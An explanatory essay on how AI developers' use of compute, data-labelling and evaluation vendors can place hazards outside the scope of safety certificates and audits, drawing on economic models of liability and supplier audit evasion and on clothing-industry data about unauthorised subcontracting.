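# Subcontracting and the displacement of risk in AI safety certification

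## What a certificate covers and what subcontracting leaves out

A safety certificate is a written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets a set of stated requirements. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to seek certificates and undergo audits as evidence that they manage the risks of what they build. A certificate or audit rating usually describes one firm, but an AI system is often the work of several, with one owning the chips, another supplying the people who label the training data, and a third testing the model before release. When the certified firm hands a hazardous activity to a vendor the auditor does not examine, the firm's result can improve while the danger to everyone else stays the same or grows.

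The scored firm is the company that holds the certificate or receives the rating, which in AI is usually the developer. The scope is the sites, systems, activities and organisations that the certificate or audit covers. Risk is displaced when a hazard moves from the scored firm to a vendor whose conduct does not affect the score.

### How a firm gets a certificate

Certification starts from a standard, a document that sets out requirements. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes many of the best-known standards but leaves certification to independent certification bodies. *ABC’s of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the steps. An assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, which is a systematic and documented examination of records and other information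 against the requirements. The certification body then decides whether the evidence is good enough and, if it is, issues the certificate. Afterwards, the body repeats some or all of the checks at intervals so that the certificate stays valid, a process called surveillance. An accreditation body may also assess whether the certification body is competent and impartial. Accreditation is optional, and ISO cautions that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable.

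All of these steps now exist for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced in January that Schellman Compliance, an accredited certification body, had certified it under this standard. BSI (2026), a British certification body, reported in March that a third national accreditor had accredited it to certify against the same standard. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

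Other audits end in a rating or a list of findings, and they differ in what the auditor examines. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report by a study group at the University of Tokyo, distinguishes audits of an AI system itself (its model, training data, software and hardware) from audits of the provider's internal controls. According to the report, the auditor can vouch only for the controls when the system is too hard to audit.

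How much an auditor sees depends partly on the standard. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but omits the heating element does not meet the objective if buyers want to know that the pot is electrically safe. What the auditor sees also depends on the scope, because a firm can apply a good standard to only half of its business. European Accreditation's *Question 36.10 Scopes of Certification* (2018) quotes the international rule, clause 8.2.2 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires a certificate to identify the standard and the activities, products and services in scope at each site, "without being misleading or ambiguous". The question arose from a furniture remover whose quality-management certificate also listed four British standards for removals and storage. European Accreditation rejected the wording because a reader might conclude that the certifier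 had checked the removals against those standards too. Applied this way, the clause stops a scope statement from implying a wider audit than took place, but it does not obviously forbid a narrow scope that is plainly stated.

The scope in AWS's announcement, for example, lists four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. That list gives customers no assurance about other AWS products, although another certificate may cover them.

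The people who rely on a certificate rarely help set its scope. Some are buyers. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum on the main quality-management standard, mentions firms that choose suppliers and public bodies that decide who may tender for contracts. Others are regulators. Carnahan and Phelps cite the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which requires independent testing of children's products. The joint statement limits what certification promises. The promise holds "for the defined certification scope", covers the firm's management system and not its products, and does not guarantee that every product will conform. A procurement officer who checks only whether a supplier is certified overlooks these limits.

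Certifiers pay some attention to vendors. GlobalSTD, a certification body, tells firms setting the scope of an environmental management system to work out how much control they have over outsourced processes and purchased goods. Ema and colleagues would go further and include a vendor's controls in the audit when the vendor runs them during development and operation and the company that hired it takes no part. AI schemes vary in how they word such duties. But an auditor who checks only how a developer manages its vendor can confirm that there is a vendor questionnaire, a signed contract and a yearly review meeting, and still learn almost nothing about what the vendor's staff do all day.

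### The vendors behind an AI developer

Few developers could avoid using vendors. Ema and colleagues observe that building AI systems with in-house resources alone is often impractical. Three types of vendor matter most for safety because of what each can access or change.

A compute supplier owns or runs the chips and data centres on which developers train and serve their models. This hardware holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, lists flaws in chip firmware among the ways an attacker could reach or modify weights.

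A data-labelling contractor supplies people who write, rank or label training data, so it can affect that data and, through it, the model's later behaviour. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre warn that outsourced annotation can obscure where data came from and how good it is, and that errors become hard to trace once a developer has trained a model on them.

An evaluation contractor is an outside firm that tests a developer's models, often before release. Some tests require a model with its safeguards switched off, to find out what it could do if it did not refuse. The contractor may then be handling an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

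These vendors have vendors of their own. A supplier's tier is its distance from the scored firm. A direct supplier is tier one, that supplier's supplier is tier two, and so on. Suppose a developer rents computing from a cloud company, which buys chips from a designer, which pays TSMC to make them. TSMC's IT provider is then at tier four, and the developer's auditor would probably not know its name. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre describe a 2018 ransomware attack on TSMC in which the attackers exploited weaknesses at a third-party IT provider.

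In a survey that Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre ran before a workshop, 78 per cent of participants (about 14 of 18) reported that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The participants came from 13 organisations in fields such as finance, transport and defence, so the survey is weak evidence about the large AI developers. Ema and colleagues describe why an auditor would struggle to see more. Contracts between the parties can make it difficult to audit several outsourcing companies, a vendor may have subcontracted to another vendor, and it may be unclear who should pay.

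### Open, hidden and shared suppliers

People who worry about AI vendors often have different problems in mind, and the remedies differ too.

The simplest case is subcontracting that the developer discloses but its certificate does not cover. Suppose a developer truthfully announces that an outside firm tests its models and that the developer's certificate covers only its own offices and staff. A buyer who reads both statements can work out that the developer's auditor never examined the testing firm. Nobody has deceived anyone, but the audit leaves out a hazard. Widening the certificate's scope would fix this, and certifying the testing firm separately might too.

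Unauthorised subcontracting means passing work to a third party without the buyer's consent. For example, a data-labelling contractor might promise a developer that it will use its own vetted staff, then send the files to a cheaper firm. This misleads the developer, whose auditor may have carefully inspected the contractor's workplace while the work was done elsewhere. Widening the scope on paper does little good until someone discovers that the other firm is involved, because the auditor does not know whom to add.

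A shared supplier is a vendor that several scored firms use, so one fault affects all of them. The 2026 incidents at a shared testing firm are an example. Such a vendor may be fully disclosed, and every client's auditor may have examined it, but each audit report covers only one client, and nobody combines the reports.

In a hypothetical example, three developers each hire a different testing firm, and each firm has a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all three developers suffer a breach in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If all three instead hire the same firm, and a breach there affects every client, that chance rises to one in a hundred. Each developer's own chance of a breach is still 1 per cent, and the expected number of affected developers per year is still 0.03. Three accurate audits, one per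 developer, would therefore give the same results in both cases and miss the higher chance of a simultaneous breach.

The problems can also overlap. Two labelling contractors may each pass work to the same third firm without permission. Their clients then share a supplier that none of them has heard of.

### How a score can improve while total harm rises

Subcontracting can displace risk even when the developer has no wish to evade the auditor. A developer may hire an outside tester because the tester has skills its own staff lack or can start sooner. It may also want independent testing, which is good practice. Carnahan and Phelps explain that third-party certification can inspire more confidence because the certifier must be free of commercial and financial pressure. Outside testing has a similar appeal, since a developer that tests its own model invites suspicion. Sending the model to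 an outsider addresses that suspicion, but it also moves a hazard beyond what the developer's certificate covers.

In a hypothetical example, a developer's activities carry an expected harm of 10 units a year: 6 from training, 2 from testing and 2 from labelling. An auditor scores the developer on the harm inside its scope, so a lower score is better. The developer then outsources testing to a vendor outside that scope.

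| Arrangement | Training | Labelling | Testing | Score | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in-house | 6 | 2 | 2 (developer) | 10 | 10 |
| Testing at a riskier vendor | 6 | 2 | 3 (vendor) | 8 | 11 |
| Testing at a specialist vendor | 6 | 2 | 1 (vendor) | 8 | 9 |

With the riskier vendor, the score improves from 10 to 8 while total harm rises from 10 to 11. With the specialist, the score also improves to 8, but total harm falls to 9. Risk moves out of the scope in both cases, though the public is better off with the specialist. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell the cases apart.

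The same holds for any numbers. If an activity carries risk *r* when the developer does it and risk *v* when the vendor does it, outsourcing it lowers the developer's score by *r* and changes total harm by *v* − *r*. Total harm therefore rises whenever *v* is larger than *r*, but the score does not include *v*. A developer gets the same credit for choosing a careful vendor as for choosing a careless one, so if careful vendors charge more, it pays extra without improving its score.

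Under a pass mark, a developer can qualify by choosing the more harmful arrangement. Suppose a regulator accepts any developer with a score of 9 or less. The developer fails if it does its own testing, with a total harm of 10, but passes if it hires the riskier vendor, with a total harm of 11.

The example assumes that auditors measure expected harm in units, when in reality they check procedures. It also assumes that all of the testing risk moves to the vendor with the work. In practice some would stay with the developer, which still has to package the model and send it to the vendor. If half a unit stayed, the score would be 8.5 with either vendor, so it still would not help the buyer tell them apart. A more serious objection is that an auditor who examines how the developer picks and supervises its vendors may catch a bad choice and give the developer a worse score for hiring the riskier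 firm. The score would then partly reflect the vendor's risk, to an extent that depends on what the auditor can find out about the vendor without auditing it.

The illustration also does not settle whether real vendors tend to be riskier or safer than the developers who hire them, and the answer may well differ between testing and labelling. The arithmetic does show how quickly the unmeasured share can grow. If the developer subcontracts labelling as well, its score falls to 6, and activities that used to account for 4 of its 10 units now take place at firms its auditor does not visit. If the testing vendor has its own certificate and passes its most hazardous tests to a tier-two firm outside that certificate's scope, the vendor's score improves too.

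## What economic models predict

Whether a vendor is riskier than the developer that hires it depends partly on how much the vendor would lose if something went wrong. Economists studied this question long before anyone audited AI companies, with power stations, schoolteachers and garment factories in mind. Several of their models predict that outsourcing will raise total risk, but only under particular assumptions, some of which fit AI developers poorly.

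### Vendors that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how such a company behaves. In the model, only the injurer can make an accident less likely. It spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident *p*(*x*) falls as *x* rises, and any accident causes a fixed loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. But the injurer's assets *y* are smaller than *L*, and it cannot lose more than it has. Under strict liability, where it must pay for every accident it causes, an injurer that is indifferent to risk therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead.

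A vendor with assets of 20 might have a 5 per cent chance each year of causing harm of 100. The expected harm is 5, but the vendor's expected payment is only 1, because it can pay at most 20. If a precaution costing 2 would cut the chance of an accident to 1 per cent, it would reduce the expected harm by 4 but save the vendor only 0.8, so the vendor would not take it.

Shavell finds that under strict liability, injurers with very few assets take no care, and that care then rises with assets. A negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took less than due care, works somewhat better because a careful injurer escapes liability. In the example, the vendor would need assets of 50 for the precaution to be worth its cost under strict liability, and 40 under negligence. With assets of 20, it skips the precaution under either rule.

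This gives a wealthy developer a reason to outsource. If the developer did the same work at the same risk, it would expect to pay 5 a year in damages, whereas the vendor has to add only 1 to its price to cover damages. Hiring the vendor saves the two firms 4 between them, and the victims bear that cost. Shavell also shows that injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause take on too many risky activities. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

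A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance, because most of the premium would cover losses that it would never have had to pay. In Shavell's model, such a firm buys none if it is indifferent to risk. A legal requirement to insure leads the firm to take proper care if the insurer can observe the firm's care and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot, the firm may take less care than it would have uninsured. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements may keep firms with few assets from operating even when they ought to be allowed to.

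The prediction fails if the vendor has more to lose than the assets a court can seize, or if a richer party is liable for its accidents. The model also assumes that victims can prove who harmed them; without that proof, even a rich injurer has little reason to take care.

### Outsourcing to avoid a stricter standard

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan observe that economists had treated injurers who are never caught and injurers who cannot pay as the same problem, and propose separating them. This matters for certification because a developer with plenty of money can still gain from a vendor's poor practices if nobody is likely to discover them.

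Suppose a developer can do some work in-house, in compliance with a standard, for 100, while a lax vendor outside the certificate's scope charges 80. If someone discovers the vendor's practices and holds the developer responsible, the developer pays a penalty of 150. If the chance of this is *d*, outsourcing costs 80 + 150*d* on average, which is cheaper than in-house work as long as *d* is below 20/150, or 13.3 per cent.

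The standard-setter then tightens the standard, and the cost of in-house compliance rises to 120. The vendor remains outside the scope and still charges 80. The chance of detection must now exceed 40/150, or 26.7 per cent, before outsourcing becomes more expensive than in-house compliance. Under the old standard, a developer facing a 20 per cent chance of detection would have kept the work in-house, at a cost of 100 against an expected 110 for outsourcing. It now outsources, because in-house compliance costs 120. Tightening the standard without widening its scope therefore increases the incentive to outsource.

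The threshold is the difference in cost divided by the penalty, so a regulator could bring it back to 13.3 per cent by doubling the penalty to 300. Extending the stricter standard to the vendor would have the same effect if it also raised the vendor's price by 20.

Switching costs weaken the motive to outsource. If moving the work costs the developer 25, outsourcing is never profitable under the old standard, and under the new one it is profitable only while the chance of detection is below 10 per cent. The developer may also not know that the vendor is lax, in which case it considers only the lower price.

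A developer that openly uses a vendor its certificate leaves out may not have broken any rule, although the word "penalty" implies that it has. In that case, there is nothing to detect until an accident happens and someone connects it to the developer. With the 5 per cent chance of an accident from the earlier example, the developer's chance of paying anything is well below either threshold.

### Attention moves to what the auditor measures

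A developer can also neglect its vendors without comparing prices. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an agent who divides effort among several tasks for a principal. The principal cannot see the effort, only imperfect measures of the results, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises with those measures. When tasks compete for the agent's time, a bonus for one draws effort away from the others. The paper's main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

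With two tasks, of which only the first can be measured, the best bonus for the first is proportional to

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the principal's gains from a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further effort on the second task rises as the agent does more of it. If the tasks compete, *C*₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. The best bonus can be zero, even for a task that the principal can measure perfectly. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the best contract is a flat fee, because any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into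 being punctual. The contractor still does some of both kinds of work for a flat fee, since the model assumes that people will do some work without extra reward.

In a principal-agent model of certification, the developer is the agent, and the buyers and regulators who favour certified firms are the principal. The developer's tasks are safety work inside the certification's scope and supervision of vendors outside it. A security engineer who could spend a day either preparing for the auditor or visiting a labelling contractor will probably prepare for the auditor, so vendor supervision can be neglected without anyone intending it.

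The result reverses when work on one task makes the other easier. A developer that builds an incident-reporting system for its audit might extend it to vendors at little extra cost, and then rewarding the audited work helps with both. When the tasks do compete, one remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Here that might mean a vendor-oversight team whose pay does not depend on the certificate. Their other remedy, a weaker bonus, is harder to arrange. In their model, a single employer sets the bonus and can lower it after seeing that it distorts the work. The reward for certification comes from thousands of buyers who each prefer certified suppliers, and they cannot easily coordinate to weaken that preference.

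The same model predicts that firms should keep work in-house when its quality is hard to measure, because independent contractors work best under strong incentives, and strong incentives need good measures. A developer following this advice would outsource routine labelling that it can spot-check and keep difficult safety tests for its own staff. But developers that want independent testing have to outsource exactly the kind of work that, under the model, they should keep in-house.

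### When more auditing makes a vendor less careful

One remedy for uninspected vendors is to inspect them often. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) models a buyer whose brand suffers if its supplier harms workers or the environment. The buyer can audit the supplier, and the supplier decides how much to spend on preventing harm and how much on deceiving the auditor.

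In a much cruder example, a vendor has a contract worth 100, which it loses if an audit finds a violation. If the vendor takes no care, a violation is certain. Taking care costs 10 and halves the chance of a violation. Hiding violations costs 20 and cuts the chance that an audit finds one by 80%. The vendor's expected cost, which includes its spending and its expected loss from losing the contract, depends on how often the buyer audits.

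| Vendor's choice | Cost if the chance of an audit is 30% | Cost if the chance of an audit is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither care nor hiding | 30 | 60 |
| Care only | 25 | 40 |
| Hiding only | 26 | 32 |
| Both | 33 | 36 |

At the lower rate, the vendor's cheapest choice is to take care. When the buyer doubles the rate, the vendor switches to hiding violations, and the chance of a violation rises from 50 per cent to 100 per cent. But the chance that the buyer finds a violation falls from 15 per cent to 12 per cent, so its audit results improve slightly even though conditions at the vendor are much worse.

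The 2016 published version of *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* calls the circumstances in which this happens the "backfiring condition". Whether it holds depends on how fast the cost of hiding information from the auditor rises as the supplier does more of it. The condition always holds if the supplier will probably succeed in hiding the information. When it holds, publicising bad audit reports and lending the supplier money also reduce the supplier's care, and even penalties for causing harm or trying to deceive the auditor may too.

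Paying the vendor less, on the other hand, can make it more careful. In the example, if the contract is worth 50 instead of 100, the vendor has less to protect by hiding. At a 60 per cent audit rate, its costs are then the same as in the 30 per cent column, so it goes back to taking care. But if the buyer cuts the contract to 25, doing nothing becomes the vendor's cheapest option.

These predictions depend on hiding being cheap and effective. If hiding cost 30 in the example, the vendor would choose care even at the higher audit rate, at a cost of 40 against 42. However, Plambeck and Taylor find that buyers' efforts to make hiding harder can also be counterproductive. They offer no systematic evidence of how common the backfiring condition is, and the published paper's claim that it is prevalent, or becoming so, rests on anecdotes.

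The results extend to unauthorised subcontracting. Even if the buyer ensures that the supplier's own site complies, for example by investing in it directly, the supplier may send part of the order elsewhere.

### Vendors further down the chain

Huang, Song and Swinney, in *Managing Social Responsibility in Multitier Supply Chains* (2022), modelled a buyer, its tier-one supplier and a tier-two supplier that may violate social or environmental standards. A violation harms all three. Each firm can spend money on improving conditions at tier two, and each maximises its own profit. The buyer's best strategy is one of three extremes: deal with tier two directly, leave the improvements entirely to tier one, or accept that nobody will make them.

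Firms may not act to prevent a violation even when doing so would benefit them jointly. Suppose a training programme would cut the chance of a violation at a tier-two firm by 20 percentage points. A violation would cost the developer 60 and its tier-one vendor 20. The programme costs 15 if the developer runs it and 10 if the vendor does. The developer's expected gain is 12 and the vendor's is 4, so neither is willing to run it, although their combined gain of 16 exceeds the cost either way. The developer could pay the vendor 10 to run it, but that makes sense only if the developer can tell whether the vendor has done so.

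More than 90 per cent of buyers delegate supervision to tier one anyway, according to Jeannette Song in *How to Achieve Sustainable Supply Chains*, an article from Fuqua School of Business. Delegation is cheaper, but tier one may spend too little on supervision because most of the cost of a violation falls on the buyer. Some buyers therefore give tier one detailed instructions or a list of approved suppliers, which *Effect of Guided Delegation and Information Proximity on Multitier Responsible Sourcing* (Tang and Song, 2023) calls guided delegation. Mattel had such a list in 2007, but one of its toy manufacturers ran out of yellow pigment and bought paint from a supplier that was not on it. The paint contained lead, and the recall cost Mattel about 110 million dollars. Song concludes that buyers should combine guided delegation with their own audits, independent of tier one.

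Huang, Song and Swinney find that some kinds of outside pressure from consumers, campaigners or governments lower responsibility in the supply chain. One plausible reason is that a tier-one vendor will make less effort if it expects a worried buyer to step in.

The model assumes that a violation at tier two hurts the buyer, so it is too optimistic where nobody can link the violation to the buyer. A developer that would never face questions about a tier-two labelling firm has no commercial reason to supervise it. Shared suppliers are a further complication, because one buyer's penalty may be too weak to change the behaviour of a supplier with many other buyers (*Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits*).

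### Reasons to expect outsourcing to reduce risk

Specialisation can outweigh the judgment-proof problem. In the earlier example, a vendor with assets of 20 refused a precaution costing 2. If it had four clients, each with the same independent risk of an accident, one precaution, such as a secure testing room, would protect all four. It would cut the chance of at least one accident in a year from about 18.5 per cent to about 3.9 per cent. The vendor would then expect to save about 2.9 by spending 2, so it would take the precaution even though it was no richer than before. A developer doing the work alone would bear the room's whole cost. However, because the four clients share a supplier, the accidents that still happen may no longer be independent.

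Reputation can also deter both the vendor and the buyer from taking risks. A court can seize only the vendor's assets of 20, but if an accident would also lose it future contracts worth 60, it has 80 at stake. The precaution then saves it 3.2 and is worth buying even for one client. For the buyer, if public anger raised the penalty in the outsourcing example from 150 to 400, a chance of detection above 5 per cent would be enough to keep the work in-house under the original standard. A buyer with a great deal to lose may supervise its vendors closely, but it can still lose control of them. Mattel had what Song describes as a longstanding commitment to responsible business, and its manufacturer still bought the wrong paint.

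Joint liability is the most direct remedy. If the law makes the developer pay whatever the vendor cannot, the developer owes 80 of any loss of 100. It then gains 3.2 from a precaution that costs 2, so it has reason to pay for the precaution itself. Shavell would extend liability in this way only if the additional party has its own assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A developer that writes the contract and can inspect the work probably has that control at tier one, but not at tier two.

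### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

The judgment-proof model fits evaluation contractors best, because a small testing firm that leaked an unreleased AI model could cause damage far larger than its assets. The judgment-proof model fits large compute suppliers less well, because they can pay for most ordinary accidents. If a catastrophe were large enough, the developer would be judgment-proof too. Outsourcing would then make less difference to anyone's incentives, because the developer could not have paid for the harm even if it had kept the work in-house.

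Labelling contractors may be just as poor, but the model also assumes that victims can identify who injured them. That is doubtful for labelling, because annotation errors are hard to trace, as Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre warned. The more likely problem is that nobody ever sues the contractor, and compulsory insurance or more assets would do little to fix that. Investigators have a better chance of tracing a leak of workers' personal data or a client's files to its source.

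The detection calculation assumes that developers outsource to save money. That is a reasonable guess for labelling, which employs many people on repetitive work. But a developer that hires an outside tester for expertise or independence might pay more than its own staff would have cost. A stricter standard may therefore increase outsourcing of testing less than the calculation implies.

The multitask result fits fairly well wherever the same few security specialists handle both the audit and the vendors. Large developers can hire more specialists, but that takes time, and the new staff will face the same incentives unless someone changes what counts towards the certificate.

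Evasion is easier for some vendors than for others. A contractor can send labelling work to another firm or country in an afternoon because it is done on a screen, but a data centre is much harder to move out of an inspector's way. Plambeck and Taylor also assume a buyer that wants its supplier to behave well and is frustrated by how little it can see. This is surely true of some developers, but others may prefer a vendor that charges little and volunteers little information, and the model will underestimate the risk from those developers.

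Developers also differ in how much power they have over the firms they hire. A large developer can probably dictate terms to a small labelling contractor that depends on it for most of its income. It has much less influence over a chip designer with a queue of customers, and it can't realistically control the designer's own suppliers directly.

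## What records and inquiries in other industries show

Economic models predict that some firms will move risky work out of an auditor's sight, but they cannot predict how often. The best evidence on frequency comes from the clothing industry, where brands have audited their suppliers for decades. After a disaster in 2013, one company began recording which orders ended up in factories it had not approved. Two factory fires in 2012 show how orders can reach unapproved factories, and how a certifier can subcontract its own inspection in much the same way.

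### Where 32,000 clothing orders went

Unauthorised subcontracting is hard to measure because suppliers have a strong incentive to hide it. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) uses data from a middleman, a company in Asia that matches clothing brands with factories and supervises production. The middleman keeps a list of authorised factories, all of which have passed a building inspection. Its staff also check every order against the buyer's specifications, usually on a date announced in advance.

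In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,129 people. Major brands whose clothes were being made there claimed they had not placed orders with any of its factories. One of the middleman's divisions then began recording whether each order had gone to a factory that was not on the list. Suppliers told the middleman's employee where the order was so that the employee could inspect it. The suppliers did not know their answers were being recorded, and the middleman did not penalise them, so they had little reason to lie. The records are therefore probably more reliable than a survey or a compliance audit would have been.

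The data cover 32,477 orders that 226 factories delivered to 30 buyers between October 2013 and May 2014. The factories sent 36.4 per cent of these orders to unauthorised subcontractors. The middleman's list of authorised factories works like the scope of a certificate. Even if inspectors had examined every building on the list perfectly, more than a third of the orders would have come from buildings they had never seen. The middleman's employees did visit those buildings to check the clothes.

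Factories differed enormously in how often they did this.

| Type of factory | Number of factories | Share of all orders | Share of its orders sent to unauthorised subcontractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never subcontracted without authorisation | 128 | 35.6% | 0% |
| Sometimes did | 72 | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Always did | 26 | 6.4% | 100% |

People in the industry call the factories in the last row "mock factories", according to *Four Myths About Unauthorized Subcontracting* (2021), an article for managers by the same three researchers. A mock factory passes the buyer's audit and then sends all the work elsewhere. The article sensibly advises brands to drop these suppliers first, but the table implies that they accounted for only about 18 per cent of the unauthorised orders. The rest came from factories that also did some of the work themselves. An auditor visiting one of those would have found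 real machines and workers, and might have had no reason to suspect subcontracting.

An unauthorised factory may be safe. Caro and colleagues treat unauthorised subcontracting as a sign of increased risk, because their data do not identify the subcontractors. Their article for managers is less careful and describes the 11 per cent of factories that always subcontracted as using a "non-compliant" subcontractor. But it also reports that many unauthorised factories in China meet higher safety standards than the average workshop in Bangladesh but lack the resources to complete the paperwork. So 36.4 per cent of orders were made in buildings that the middleman could not vouch for, while the share made in dangerous conditions is unknown and could be much smaller.

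### What predicted an unauthorised order

Caro and colleagues tested several possible predictors of subcontracting: whether the factory had subcontracted its previous order, how the price compared with the factory's usual price for that type of product, how far ahead the buyer had ordered, whether the factory specialised in the product, and whether the buyer was a well-known brand. Some factories subcontract far more than others whatever the order, so the researchers analysed changes from one order to the next within the same factory, which removes any permanent difference between factories. A buyer might also offer less to a factory it already suspected of subcontracting. To reduce this problem, the researchers used prices and lead times from earlier orders as instruments, which are stand-ins that the current decision to subcontract could not have influenced.

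The previous order was by far the strongest predictor. If a factory had subcontracted it without authorisation, the next order was about 31 percentage points more likely to be subcontracted that way too, which almost doubles the average chance. The researchers favour workload as the explanation. A factory that has accepted too many orders sends some of them out, and it is usually still too busy when the next one arrives. It may be afraid that a buyer it turns down will never come back. But a factory might also send out similar orders together, such as the same shirt in two colours, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The article for managers again makes a stronger claim than the paper, that capacity matters more than price.

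Price mattered less than the outsourcing calculation in the previous section might suggest. An order priced 25 per cent below the factory's usual level was about 3 percentage points more likely to go to an unauthorised subcontractor. This only partly tests that calculation, because the researchers knew what the buyer paid the factory but not how much the factory saved by subcontracting. The result does not contradict Plambeck and Taylor's finding that paying a supplier less can make it more careful, because that finding concerns suppliers who spend money on deceiving an auditor, whereas these suppliers faced no penalty and had nothing to hide.

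Factories sent 24 per cent of rush orders to unauthorised subcontractors, compared with 38 per cent of orders placed with more than two months' notice. One possible explanation is that buyers tend to order basic clothes early and fashionable ones late, and a small informal workshop can sew a plain T-shirt but may not manage anything more complicated. Another is that factory managers forget about an order placed months ago until the deadline is close.

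Orders from well-known brands were about 8 percentage points less likely to go to an unauthorised subcontractor, which fits the argument that buyers with more reputation to lose supervise their suppliers more closely. The raw gap was much wider, at 5.9 per cent of well-known brands' orders against 37.1 per cent of other buyers' orders. Most of that gap disappears in the analysis within factories, so much of the well-known brands' good record may come from choosing factories that rarely subcontract. These brands placed only 2.2 per cent of the orders, or roughly 700, so this result rests on much less data than the others.

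Specialising in a product made no clear difference to whether a factory subcontracted an individual order for it. But factories that made more than four types of product subcontracted more than average, and the researchers advise buyers to be wary of suppliers who claim they can make anything.

### Could the buyers have known?

The middleman had originally wanted to predict which orders would go to unauthorised subcontractors. Caro and colleagues fitted simple models to the earlier orders and tested them on the later ones. A model given each factory's past behaviour and the details of the order was right for between 82 and 85 per cent of orders, depending on where the researchers divided the data. Guessing that no order would go to an unauthorised subcontractor was right for between 48 and 62 per cent. Adding what the factory had done with its previous order raised the model's accuracy to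 at least 92 per cent, although a buyer would rarely have that information in time.

Almost all of this accuracy comes from knowing the factory. Given only the details of the order, the model was right 51 to 67 per cent of the time and missed most of the unauthorised orders. For a factory with no recorded history, the researchers could predict from its other characteristics whether it would subcontract at all, with 63 to 80 per cent accuracy.

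When the researchers trained the better model on the first 80 per cent of the orders, it missed only 8 per cent of the later unauthorised ones but wrongly flagged 28 per cent of the rest. A buyer who investigated every flagged order would spend a lot of time on honest suppliers. The researchers acknowledge that suppliers might also start to hide their subcontracting once they noticed that buyers were using their answers against them. The model would then become less accurate.

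All these results come from one division of one company. It mostly sold mass-market clothes by lesser-known brands to North American buyers, who placed 99.3 per cent of the orders. The researchers could not see what the factories made for anyone else and had only eight months of data from a seasonal industry. They do not generalise to the whole clothing industry, but they argue that their estimates are conservative because unauthorised subcontracting was under unusual scrutiny in the months after Rana Plaza.

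The study is even weaker evidence about how often an AI company's vendors subcontract without permission. The value of keeping records does seem likely to carry over, though. The middleman could predict well because its staff had asked a simple question about every order and recorded the answer. A developer that has never asked its labelling contractors where the work takes place has no such records on which to base predictions.

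### Small firms and injury rates

Clothing brands usually want their suppliers to follow the rules, or at least say they do. Companies with dangerous operations may have a stronger reason to want someone else to carry them out. Shavell's judgment-proof model implies that hazardous work should drift towards firms with few assets. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) looked for this drift in US industry and estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. The increase fits the model's prediction, but a count of companies does not show whether the small firms injured more people than large ones would have done with the same work.

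The usual measure of workplace injuries in the United States is the recordable injury rate, which is the number of recordable injuries multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked. Since 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, the rate is roughly the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers a year. Many companies use it to choose contractors.

A company can easily lower its recorded injury rate by subcontracting dangerous work. Under US rules, a company records injuries to the people it supervises day to day, and a contractor that supervises its own staff records theirs. Suppose a plant has 200 workers and 8 injuries a year, or 4 per 100 workers, and 3 of those injuries are to its 20 maintenance workers. If it hands maintenance to a contractor that supervises its own people, and the total stays at 8 injuries, the plant records only 5 among its remaining 180 workers,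 and its rate falls to about 2.8.

A fair comparison between contractors and direct employees has to compare people doing the same jobs. The contractor's rate of 15 in this example is high, but maintenance was just as dangerous when the plant did it, so the contractor may be no more careless than the plant was.

For small contractors, the rate also depends mostly on luck. A contractor with 50 workers and a true rate of 2 will average one injury a year. If injuries occur independently, it has a 37 per cent chance of reporting none in a given year. A contractor of the same size that is twice as dangerous will still report a rate no worse than the safer firm's in about 39 per cent of years. A buyer who picks the contractor with the lowest rate may therefore be picking the one that had a good year. Hallowell and colleagues (2021) concluded in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of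 Safety Performance* that differences in the rate are almost entirely random.

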